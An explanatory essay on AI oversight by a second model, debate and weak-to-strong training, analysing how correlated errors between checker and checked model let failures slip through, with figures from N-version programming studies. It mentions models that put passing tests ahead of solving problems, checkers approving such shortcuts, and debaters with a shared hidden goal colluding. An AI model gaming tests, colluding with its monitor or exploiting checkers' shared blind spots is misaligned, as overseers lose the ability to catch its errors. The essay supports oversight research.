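The simplest form of AI oversight uses a second model to check the first one's work. If the checker is a copy of the first, the main threat is sampling consistency, because the copy will probably repeat the original's mistakes. Asking the copy to judge the answer instead of producing its own may not help. A model that always answers that 7 × 8 = 54 will approve a solution that relies on this error, unless its judgment contradicts its own answer. Greater logical consistency therefore makes self-checking less useful for catching any mistakes that remain.

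Using a different model as the checker helps if its repeated errors fall on different cases from the first model's. But two models with the same bad disposition could fail together in many kinds of task. If both tend to put passing tests ahead of solving the problem, the checker may approve shortcuts in code, research and bookkeeping. Dispositional consistency creates this risk, and testing the pair on only one kind of task could miss it.

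In debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, a human judge picks the winner, and training rewards the winning model. Dung and Mai explain that the method assumes it is easier to argue for the truth than for a falsehood. Because the rules assign the sides, one debater has to attack a wrong answer even if both models would have given it. An error that both models repeatedly make should therefore do less harm in debate than when one model checks the other's answer and is free to agree.

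The debater still has to find the flaw, so debate needs two models with different blind spots and a judge who doesn't share them. Logical consistency could be a threat, because a set of false beliefs that fit together gives the opponent no contradiction to point out. Dispositional consistency is a greater threat, because debaters that have the same hidden goal in every situation may collude whatever the topic. Debate has mathematical guarantees under idealised assumptions, but Dung and Mai knew of no highly capable general system that had been trained this way.

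Weak-to-strong training can tolerate many mistakes by the weaker model (the teacher), as long as the stronger model doesn't learn a pattern from them. Scattered wrong labels contain no rule to learn, so it matters little whether the teacher would repeat them. A false rule that the teacher applies to many related questions is much worse, even if its answers are logically consistent, as Wilson and colleagues' experiment with the length rule suggests. Dispositional consistency is also a threat, because a teacher with the same bias in every subject would pose the same danger more widely.

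The stronger model also needs to make different mistakes from its teacher, or it can't correct the teacher's labels. Dung and Mai report that weak-to-strong training works better if it encourages the stronger model to rely on its own predictions. This could help the model depart from a bad teacher's labels, but it could also reinforce the model's own errors, as consistency training can.

### What could make failures less correlated

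One remedy is to give each check different evidence. *Physics in Safety and Safety in Physics* suggests protection systems that measure different physical quantities or use different technologies and power sources. Aircraft, for example, carry speed and altitude instruments based on different physical principles. For an AI-written program, one check could read the code while another runs it. In the satellite catalogue project, the source's own documentation provided such separate evidence and exposed the shared errors.

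However, two monitors that watch different data could still make the same mistake if one model interprets both. Littlewood and colleagues warn of a similar problem with sensors. Using separate sensors makes physical breakdowns less correlated, but the software that interprets their readings can still contain similar design faults.

Deliberate differences in method also help only if they change which cases are hard. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs written by 12 models for 224 problems, in five languages and with three styles of prompt. It calculated how much a majority vote improved results, as a share of the improvement expected if the programs failed independently.

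| Groups of five programs | Share of the possible improvement |
|---|---|
| All groups | 44% |
| Same style of prompt | 42% |
| Same programming language | 37% |
| Same model | 24% |

Changing the model helped most, changing the language helped a little, and changing the prompt hardly mattered, even though one prompt style asked for unconventional solutions. Programs in different languages can still share a mistake. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* reports 146 pairs of programs in different languages where both programs failed on some inputs. In 81 of those pairs, the two programs failed on exactly the same inputs.

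Littlewood and colleagues conclude that engineers must measure independence, since nobody can infer it from a design. Large correlations are easy to detect. If two checks each miss 1% of cases, 10,000 cases should produce about one joint failure if the checks are independent, but about 31 if their failures have a correlation of 0.3. Confirming a very low joint failure rate is much harder. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 0.01%, testers need about 30,000 cases without a joint failure. They could instead try the second check only on cases that the first has missed. About 300 of these would be enough, but collecting them would take some 30,000 ordinary cases, and artificial ones may not be representative.

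For the most critical software, Butler and Finelli of NASA conclude in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent. A measurement of how often versions fail together can also go out of date. *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software* examines how debugging makes each version more reliable but may make the versions less diverse. Retraining two models on the same list of failures could have the same effect.

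Another option is to accept a checker that makes more mistakes, but different ones. An independent check that fails 25% of the time can do as well as a correlated one that fails 5% of the time. Dung and Mai apply this reasoning to research and argue that less correlated techniques should often take priority over more reliable ones. But a weaker checker may raise more false alarms, and its extra mistakes can cancel the benefit of its independence, as happened with some pairs of models from different families.

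### When accuracy matters more

Two checks cannot both fail more often than the better one fails, so making that check more accurate can help more than making the pair independent. If two checks each miss 1% of cases with a correlation of 0.3, 0.31% of cases get past both. Replacing them with checks that each miss 0.2% lowers this to 0.16%, even if the correlation rises to 0.8.

Nogueira and colleagues found that groups of five programs from the same model solved 94% of problems by majority vote, compared with 91% for groups from different models. Their figures imply that single programs in the same-model groups were right about 92% of the time or more, compared with 88% for all programs. Voting achieved much less of its possible gain in the same-model groups, so they did better because their individual programs were more accurate, not because their errors were more diverse.

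In this study, stronger models' failures were less similar to those of other models, but Goel and colleagues found the opposite on multiple-choice questions. The two studies used different tasks and measures of similarity, so it isn't safe to assume that either trend holds for a new pair of models.

Accuracy is not enough when the acceptable failure rate is far below what any single check can achieve. If the best available checks each miss 1% of cases and the acceptable rate is 0.01%, a second check has to catch 99% of what the first misses. An error correlation of 0.01 would double the joint failure rate to about 0.02%.
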